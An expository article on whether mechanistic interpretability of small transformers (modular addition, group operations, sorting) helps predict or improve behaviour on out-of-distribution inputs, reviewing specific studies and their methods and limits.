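# Whether mechanistic interpretability findings on small models improve robustness on unfamiliar inputs

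## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability research uses a trained neural network's weights and internal activations to work out what algorithm the network runs. Its most complete results come from small transformers, which have the same architecture as current language models but are far smaller. Researchers have trained such models on modular addition, sorting, bracket matching, and the motion of oscillators and planets. They hope that knowing a network's algorithm will let them predict where it will fail and perhaps fix it. Whether findings on small models have made networks more reliable on unfamiliar inputs is a disputed empirical question.

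Researchers usually train a network on one sample of inputs and test it on another sample from the same source. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and inputs from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). A network can get every in-distribution input right and still fail on inputs just outside the distribution, because many different computations give the same answers on the training inputs but different answers on others. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small bracket classifiers that all reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution but followed different rules on OOD inputs. This is commonly called underspecification, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

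In larger networks, too, performance on unfamiliar inputs can vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights but with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies score alike on ordinary test pairs but vary widely on pairs where the second sentence reuses the words of the first without following from it, such as "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge". In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the seed changed only the order of the training examples given to pretrained image models. Even so, in the two configurations that generalised best, one or two seeds out of five did much worse than the rest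 on all three out-of-distribution test sets.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports minimal variation across 45 training runs, covering five kinds of model and three datasets. With four exceptions, the confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped, both in distribution and out of distribution. That is only three runs per combination, too few to detect a rare bad seed, but it is evidence against assuming that results depend heavily on the seed in every task.

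Test accuracy does not show which networks will fail, and one response is to look inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists guarantees beyond the tested distribution among the purposes that most need mechanistic analysis. It also notes that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption it calls largely untested. One reason to doubt the assumption is that researchers usually work out an explanation on familiar inputs, so it may omit parts of the network that matter only on unfamiliar ones. Another is that a correct explanation may not provide a remedy. An engineer might know exactly why a network fails on long sequences and still be unable to fix it, or might improve the network by adding data without learning why that worked. Understanding a model, predicting its behaviour on new inputs and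 improving that behaviour are separate achievements, and evidence for one is at most indirect evidence for the others.

### How a small transformer computes

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which might be digits, brackets or words. It looks up a learned vector for each token, called an embedding, and usually combines it with information about the token's position. In physics tasks, the input is often a list of measured numbers, and a linear map replaces the lookup. The resulting vector at each position is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output.

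Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. A head turns the residual vector $h_t$ at position $t$ into a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$, where the $W$ matrices are learned. It compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ and converts the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

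$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The sum runs over every position that $t$ may draw information from, which in a causal transformer means $t$ and the positions before it. The weights are positive and add to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern on that input. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$.

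An unfamiliar input can disrupt this. Suppose the one relevant position gets a score of 2 (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$) and every other position gets 0. The relevant position receives 79% of the attention among three positions, but only 28% among twenty. Only the length has changed, not the learned matrices, so a head that reliably picks out the right token on short training sequences may spread its attention too widely on long ones.

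The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. If one leaves aside the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, the residual stream after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A last linear map turns this vector into the output: a score for each possible next token, a class label or a numerical forecast. The sum makes the architecture convenient to study, as Barez and colleagues explain, because researchers can split the result into contributions from individual components. A mechanism, or circuit, is the set of parts that produce a given behaviour, along with the computation they carry out together.

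When models with one to three layers are trained on synthetic tasks, the experimenter knows the intended rule and can generate inputs of any length or kind with the right answers attached. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times, so experimenters can test whether an internal structure accompanies a behaviour across many networks. Li and colleagues concede that both conditions may be missing for real-world models. A finding on one small network also doesn't establish which other networks it applies to. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and proposes several ways in which mechanisms in different language models might correspond.

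When two rules fit all the training data, the "intended" rule is the one the experimenter had in mind. A network that learns the other rule is consistent with every training example, so it is wrong only by the experimenter's standard.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out-of-distribution" covers several quite different situations, and a network may cope with one and fail at another.

- Unseen combinations of seen tokens. A network trained on part of an addition table meets 17 + 58 for the first time, having seen both numbers in other sums. If the experimenter held sums back at random, this is an ordinary held-out test. It becomes a shift in distribution when the gap is systematic, for example when 58 never appeared in second place.
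- Longer sequences. Correct behaviour beyond the longest training example is called length generalisation. Besides the dilution of attention just described, the network may have to use position information that training never adjusted.
- Deeper nesting. A string of brackets can have a familiar length and still contain more levels than any training string.
- Rare cases inside the training range. A network that always fails on one input in 10,000 still has an accuracy of 99.99%, and a test set of 1,000 examples will probably miss the fault altogether.
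- New physical parameters. The law stays the same, but a spring is stiffer or a planet heavier than any in the training data.
- A new system. The network moves from springs to pendulums, say, or from one force law to another. Success here would be a sign that it has a world model, an internal representation of the state and laws of the system behind the data, though a network can also forecast well without one.

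Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training set. An input of length 50 is unfamiliar to a network trained on lengths up to 40 but routine for one trained on lengths up to 100, so a claim of robustness means little unless it comes with both the training range and the test range.

### The tools and their limits

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, which researchers train to read some quantity (the current bracket depth, the velocity of a planet) from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the quantity can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use it. A flexible probe may even compute the quantity itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In this control, researchers train the same sort of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If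 a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it cannot read.

Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a component. The researcher removes or flattens the component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, or by making an attention head attend equally to all positions, and measures how the behaviour changes. A large drop in performance suggests that the component was necessary, although a crude intervention can also push the rest of the network into states it never normally enters. No drop is weak evidence that the component is unused, because a redundant pathway may have compensated. That pathway may not work on unfamiliar inputs, even if it works on the test inputs.

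Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one that the network computed on a different input. If $M$ is a measure of performance, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, the effect of patching component $S$ on input $x$ is

$$M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\tilde{h}$ the substituted value. Suppose that patching one vector from a run on "3 + 4" into a run on "3 + 5" changes the answer from 8 to 7. The vector then carries information about the second number, and later layers act on it. By patching everything outside a proposed circuit, researchers can also test whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely compact, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. All such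 tests hold for the pairs of inputs that the researcher chose, and a circuit that suffices for those may still leave out edge cases.

Dimensionality reduction reduces activations with many coordinates to a few coordinates that people can plot. Its most familiar form, principal component analysis, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The plot may suggest a mechanism, such as numbers arranged in a circle. But variance is a poor guide to importance, because the computation may depend on a direction with little variance, and a direction that hardly varies on training inputs may vary a great deal on others. Any simplified proxy, a reduced copy of a model that researchers study in place of the original, may likewise leave out something that the computation depends on or that matters only on other inputs.

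An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs on the inputs it is claimed to cover. The range of inputs matters because an explanation can be faithful on the training distribution but false on inputs just outside it.

### How a finding could help, and how to tell

The most modest use of a finding is to predict which inputs a network will get wrong. This doesn't change the network, but its users can avoid giving it those inputs. Li and colleagues compare such warnings to the engineering tolerances that come with a well-understood instrument.

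Developers could also use prediction to choose between networks. Given twenty with equal test scores, they could keep the one whose internal structure suggests it learned the right rule. Other selection criteria are not always dependable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines "lucky" seeds, which produce networks with unusually strong proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. For models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robustness on one test set correlated with robustness on a second at 96.6% or better. For those trained on Mars Frost, another image dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. A criterion based on internal structure would also need to be checked on a second test set.

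Researchers may also use a diagnosis to decide what to alter in the data, the input format or the architecture to shift the inductive bias, which is whatever makes training more likely to reach some solutions than others. They may instead edit the trained weights or activations directly, or replace the network with an extracted program that does the same job. They may also keep the network and use its mechanism to prove a bound on its errors. A proof gives the strongest assurance of these options, but only for the inputs it covers. Robustness proofs for image models cover tiny changes to a given picture, and a proof of that kind would not show what a sorting network does with a list twice the usual length.

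Reports of success along any of these routes call for the same three checks.

1. Did the finding come before the improvement? Researchers sometimes fix a model by trial and error and then open it up to see why the fix worked. The explanation may be perfectly true, but it did not produce the gain.
2. Did anyone measure the gain outside the training distribution? A higher score on held-out examples of the familiar kind does not settle the matter. Neither does a score on unfamiliar inputs that the researchers used to choose among possible fixes, since those inputs had become part of development.
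3. Did the researchers compare the result with a method that does not look inside the model? More varied data, stronger regularisation, or picking the best of several seeds on a small OOD test may achieve as much for less work. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines of this sort among the field's recurrent weaknesses. For ablations and similar tests of a mechanism they also ask for a comparison with random components of matched size, and the same control makes sense for an edit, because disturbing a network almost anywhere will change its behaviour somewhat.

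## Modular addition and how far its explanation reaches

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. The small networks that learn it are among the most thoroughly analysed in the field, so they are a good test of how much a nearly complete explanation of a network reveals about its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model takes three tokens ($a$, $b$ and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The model soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set). After around 10,000 epochs,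 its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement after memorisation "grokking".

### The Fourier algorithm

The trained weights showed that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

1. The embedding turns each number into sines and cosines. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This network relies on five key frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
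2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. With $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, the two trigonometric identities they rely on are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights combine these results with $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ to give $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
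4. The network adds up these cosines over the five frequencies, giving each frequency its own weight. The total is the logit, or score, for $c$.

Attention can perform the multiplication in step 2 because it multiplies a value vector, which depends on one number, by an attention weight, which can depend on the other.

A smaller case, modulus 7 with $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, shows the arithmetic. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees. This is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores for the seven candidates, with every frequency weighted equally, are as follows.

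| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. A second frequency widens the gap to 1.60, because numbers that are adjacent on one circle are further apart on the other. Extra frequencies matter more at modulus 113, where the gap with one frequency would be only about 0.0015.

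Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one key frequency from the logits sharply raised the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

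Knowing the mechanism therefore led to an edit that slightly improved the network. But the network's accuracy was already close to perfect, and the test pairs came from the same addition table as the training pairs.

### Watching the circuit form

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the same network. They defined two progress measures, which track how a mechanism develops during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the general algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

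For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training data. The Fourier circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, but the test loss hardly changed. Weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised solution by about epoch 14,000, and test performance jumped only during this last phase. Most of the general mechanism was already in place at epoch 9,000, but someone watching only test accuracy would have thought the network was failing.

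The measures are weak forecasting tools because one needs the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically apply progress measures retroactively, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not predict when the jump would come. Varma and colleagues (2023), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, did make predictions in advance, using a related account. They explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that differ in efficiency under weight decay. From this they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", where a network that had generalised slips back to poor test accuracy, and "semi-grokking", where the late jump is only partial.

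### Clock and Pizza

Similar networks can also solve the task without multiplying sines and cosines in the attention layer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the rotation method the Clock and compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight, so it cannot multiply one number's embedding by a quantity that depends on the other number.

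The network with constant attention averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on a circle:

$$\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big),\ \sin\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big)\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can tell the answer from the slice of the disc in which the midpoint lies. This is the Pizza algorithm. The MLP doubles the angle, which it can do using only absolute values, and the score for a candidate $c$ becomes

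$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock's score lacks the first factor, which is small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint then falls close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the modulus-7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second, so the right answer leads by 0.34 for the first pair but only 0.08 for the second. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers differently and gives 6 + 3 a factor of 0.90, so a network with several circles can compensate for the pairs that each circle handles poorly.

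Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With a single circle, the constant-attention network's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the formula implies. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got everything right. The explanation had predicted which inputs a network would get wrong once circles were removed. Ordinary tests would not have distinguished the two networks, because both had perfect accuracy when intact.

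Changing the mix of constant and ordinary attention switched networks between the two behaviours. More ordinary attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched to the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

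Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and examined the inputs to each group. With either kind of attention, two principal components captured more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs and formed the filled disc associated with the Pizza. The disc appeared even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

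*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives one description that covers both. At modulus 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds most strongly about every 59/15, or 3.93, numbers, so if it responds to $a$ it also responds to $a \pm 4$. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. Groups with other frequencies narrow it to other sets, until only one candidate is in all of them. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works in a similar way. For example, any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and by 5.

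Although the two networks share the disc, Zhong and colleagues measured differences in their outputs. The right answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$ in the constant-attention network and much less in the other. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the description includes. The dependence on $a-b$ is more useful for predicting errors than either classification, because it identifies the input pairs with the smallest margin.

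### Two explanations of the same kind of network

A sharper disagreement arose over a generalisation of modular addition. A group is a mathematical system in which any two elements combine to give a third, subject to a few rules. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, in which two elements are combined by doing one rearrangement after the other.

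Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, into the single rearrangement $ab$. They concluded that the network replaces each rearrangement $a$ with a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case. They supported this account by showing that the traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the larger family also raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

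In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a rearrangement is even or odd. The network's neurons respond to cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5".

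One neuron could detect that set by comparing two positions. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some position, and the second moves the contents of some position to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 only if those two positions are the same. The neuron receives a number between −4 and 4 that encodes the first position and another that encodes the second with the opposite sign, so the two cancel when the positions match. Twenty-five kinds of detector, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

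Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account. A network that counts how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share will produce scores that correlate with the traces, even if it never multiplies a matrix. Stander and colleagues therefore looked for an intervention that would distinguish the two accounts. The networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, so a neuron misses every mismatch that gives it a negative total. If the coset account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help each neuron detect mismatches. Across 128 networks, this change lowered the loss and left accuracy at 100%, which the matrix account does not predict. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one of a neuron's two inputs but stayed at 100% when they reversed both, as expected if the two inputs must cancel.

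Later work suggests that both explanations were incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices shuffle. For one family, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix for a rearrangement shuffles them the same way the rearrangement shuffles the five objects. The matrices and the cosets both describe this structure. Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which was at least 95% for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

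The first explanation had passed its ablation tests, on a task where researchers can check every possible input. The tests showed which parts of the activity mattered, but not what those parts computed. A similar mistake about the computation would be harder to find on tasks with too many inputs to check.

### What recurs across training runs

Even where researchers agree on the algorithm, its details vary with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same group with different seeds differed in which families of matrices they used and how many. A finding about one network is more useful if it describes something other networks share.

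*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) uses an automatic method to look for such shared structure. The method finds the directions in a layer's activations that vary across inputs and affect the output, and keeps the strongest few as a candidate "core". Schiffman then checks that the core alone preserves the network's performance and that removing it brings performance close to chance. In three small transformers trained to predict a four-state random process, the weights had almost nothing in common and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Yet each core had three dimensions out of 64, and a change of coordinates turned one almost exactly into another.

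Schiffman also applied the method to three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53. Compact cores appeared when the networks grokked, and fitting a linear map to the effect of adding 1 revealed rotations without first assuming a Fourier algorithm. The three networks used different sets of frequencies. With further training under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for good performance stayed the same, but breaking a network required removing many more, because it now held many redundant copies of the computation.

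A penalty on large weights produces redundancy because it applies to squared weights. One frequency with amplitude 1 has a penalty of 1. Four frequencies with amplitude 1/4 each have a total penalty of 4 × 1/16, or 1/4, and give the right answer the same lead over other answers if each contributes equally per unit of amplitude. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore spreads the amplitude over every available frequency.

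The same reasoning gives a forecast of when grokking will occur. A modulus $p$ allows about $p/2$ frequencies, and the more there are, the faster the right answer's lead grows. The predicted delay between memorisation and generalisation is

$$\tau(p) = -\Omega \log\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right) \approx \frac{\Omega\, p_{\text{crit}}}{p},$$

where $\Omega$ is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and $p_{\text{crit}}$ is the modulus below which grokking should never happen. Once Schiffman had fitted the two constants, the curve matched the measured delays closely ($R^2 = 0.995$), with $p_{\text{crit}}$ at about 21. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 had not grokked after 50,000 steps. The fitted formula implies that going from modulus 53 to 113 shortens the delay by roughly 60%.

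Redundancy may be only part of the explanation, because a larger modulus usually brings more training pairs, and Nanda and colleagues found that enough data removes the delay altogether. Their network also still relied on just five frequencies after 40,000 epochs with weight decay, although Schiffman's derivation implies an incentive to spread across more. The derivation assumes that frequencies occupy nearly separate parts of the weights, and overlap between them would weaken that incentive, which might explain the difference. The formula predicts when a network will master its addition table, not how it will handle inputs from outside the table.

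### A closed domain

The held-out pairs in these experiments are new combinations of familiar numbers, but some are training pairs in reverse order. A network might be trained on 17 + 58 and tested on 58 + 17, for example. If a random 30% of ordered pairs go into training, about 30% of the test pairs will have their reverse in the training set.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, closed that loophole by keeping each pair and its mirror image on the same side of the split. They trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, on addition modulo 23. Pictures of the letters A to W stand for the numbers, and the model must draw the letter for the sum. It trained on 90% of the pairs, leaving only about 28 unordered pairs for validation. The model still grokked, and its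 activations combined sines and cosines at four frequencies using the same identities. This is good evidence that the Fourier solution does not depend on mirrored pairs or on a transformer that picks its answer from a list.

In a version with 256 pictures of each letter, the model worked out the sum early in the denoising process and then refined the drawing. Kim and colleagues inserted a wrong answer at various stages to see whether the model could still correct it. A measure of how widely the model's activity was spread over frequencies predicted fairly well when it no longer could ($R^2 = 0.84$). Here an internal signal does predict a failure, but the pairs still combine the same 23 letters, and the paper leaves open whether the mechanism applies beyond modular addition.

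The algorithm does not cover numbers without a trained embedding. Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings in their networks as memorised lookup tables, and the Fourier network's embedding is likewise a table with one entry for each number from 0 to 112. It has no entry for 113, and the network cannot work one out because its input identifies only which token is present, not the number's digits or size. The modulus is also fixed because it determines the spacing of the angles.

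If the experimenter left out one number, say 58, from every training pair, no training example would correct that number's entry in the network's lookup table. Weight decay at the strength Nanda and colleagues used would shrink the entry almost to zero over 40,000 epochs. In the idealised algorithm, all the products involving 58 would then vanish and every candidate answer would get the same score. Anyone who knows that the network looks its inputs up in a table could predict this failure without Fourier analysis.

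The analysis does suggest a repair, which is to set the missing number's embedding by hand, using the vacant angle on each circle. This would directly test whether understanding the mechanism can improve the network on an input absent from training. The experiments on held-out pairs do not test this, because every number in them already had a trained embedding. There are no vacant angles for numbers from 113 up, so an engineer would have to work out the remainder first and give the new token that remainder's existing embedding.

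## Different algorithms behind equal training accuracy in sorting, brackets and state tracking

Lists, bracket strings and sequences of instructions can be longer than anything in training, unlike an addition table, which has a fixed size. Researchers can therefore give longer inputs to several networks that solve the same training task and see whether differences in how they work lead to differences in behaviour.

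### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting is the clearest example so far. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers $K$ different integers between 1 and $N$ in random order, followed by a separator token. The model then writes them from smallest to largest, one at a time. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, it should write 2, 4, 7, 9. After writing 4, it has to find the smallest input number above 4, which is 7. The difference between the two numbers, here 3, is the gap.

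The models have two layers with one attention head each, although one attention layer is enough for this task. They have no positional encodings to mark each number's place in the list. Most trained only on lists of 16 numbers. Training lasted 60,000 steps and continued long after accuracy reached 100%.

The training runs differed only in their initial weights, yet the finished models fell into two groups. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, the models they call single-stage still sorted every list of 16 correctly, while those they call two-stage got almost none right. With that layer in place, the two-stage models stayed almost perfect on longer lists and the single-stage models failed. Removing the layer and testing on lists of the familiar length had therefore separated the models that would cope with longer lists from those that would not.

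In a single-stage model, attention from the number just written falls mostly on the correct next number but partly on slightly larger ones. The model sometimes answers correctly even when a wrong number gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that attention selects a few candidates and the MLP layers choose among them.

### Why longer lists are harder

Longer lists are more crowded. The $K$ numbers divide the range from 0 to $N+1$ into $K+1$ gaps, so the mean gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. The chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. For numbers up to 512, this gives:

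| List length $K$ | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 30.2 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of gaps equal to 1 | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Closely spaced numbers can cause errors even when the list is no longer than usual. Single-stage models fail on scrambled lists of consecutive integers, which practically never occur in training, while two-stage models trained on lists of 12 or more sort them perfectly. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 with numbers up to 256 got 89% of the positions right on such lists, or about three mistakes per list. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes, presumably because a quarter of the gaps between neighboring numbers in their sorted training lists were already 1.

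A single pair of neighbouring integers probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty. With numbers up to 512, such a pair occurs on average about once in every two training lists of 16, and the models got their training lists right. A run of consecutive integers, however, puts many near-identical candidates just above the current number.

Training on long lists creates the opposite weakness, because large gaps become rare. Every model handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly on larger ones, and that size shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models typically handled larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

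### How the two layers share the work

In two-stage models, what each attention layer does seems to depend on the gap. As the gap grows, the first layer's attention shifts from the unsorted input to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the answer. With the second attention layer removed, two-stage models no longer sort whole lists correctly, but most can still find the next number when the gap is 1. A minority cannot, so there is more than one solution even among two-stage models.

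Gatmiry and colleagues tested the division by forcing attention onto a wrong number and counting how often the model then wrote that number. They used 23 two-stage models with lists of 32 numbers, each up to 512. When they redirected the first layer's attention, they changed only that layer's direct contribution to the output, not its input to the second layer. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer, though success rates varied widely between models. On about 20% of inputs, both interventions worked. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer almost never worked, while redirecting the second almost always did.

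At ordinary gaps the first layer also seems to help the second. The second layer's attention is strongest on the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. The researchers propose that the first layer passes on a rough upper bound, so the second has to search only between the current number and that bound. To test this, they set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second layer attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced target, and it rose with the target before levelling off at around 300.

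The interventions show that the first layer can influence where the second one attends, but not that this influence makes long lists easier to sort. That remains a hypothesis, as does the idea that specialisation by gap explains the two-stage models' success on crowded lists. There is some support for specialisation. Among two-stage models trained on lists of only 4, those whose first layer attended more to the input at a gap of 1 tended to be more accurate on lists of 256 ($r = 0.77$). The upper-bound account may explain success on moderately long lists, but not on the most crowded ones, because the pattern broke down when the forced target was very close to the current number.

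Needing only the first attention layer is also a warning sign only in some architectures. Among models with four layers of one head each, those that needed only their first attention layer failed on long lists, while those that needed two or more succeeded. But when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, they found a setting in which every model needed only its first attention layer and still sorted long lists correctly. One-layer models with two heads also sorted long lists correctly. Applying the ablation test to two-headed models would therefore reject models that sort long lists correctly.

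### Steering the outcome

The size of the initial weights largely determines which solution a model learns. With numbers up to 128 and an initial scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 made none of them two-stage. A plausible reason is that larger initial weights produce larger early gradients, so one layer may solve the task before the other has learned anything useful. Raising the second layer's scale too far had a small drawback, as some of the resulting two-stage models did worse on long lists.

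Task difficulty and model size also affect which algorithm a model learns. Nearly all models were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. With the range fixed at 256, widening the embedding from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage models from 100% to zero. Models seem to use the second layer when one narrow layer has trouble telling neighbouring numbers apart.

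Choosing the initial scale based on a finding about the models' internals improves performance outside the training distribution, but simpler methods can achieve the same result. Adding a second head also removed the failure, and a developer could train several models and keep one that sorts long lists.

### When the simpler solution is better

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, and simple solutions to generalise better than complicated ones. Sorting is a counterexample if using one attention layer is simpler than using two, but finding the smallest number in a list fits the expectation. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture on this task with lists of 16 numbers up to 4,096, now allowing repeats. Again some models used the second attention layer and some did not, but this time the models that used only one layer did better on longer lists.

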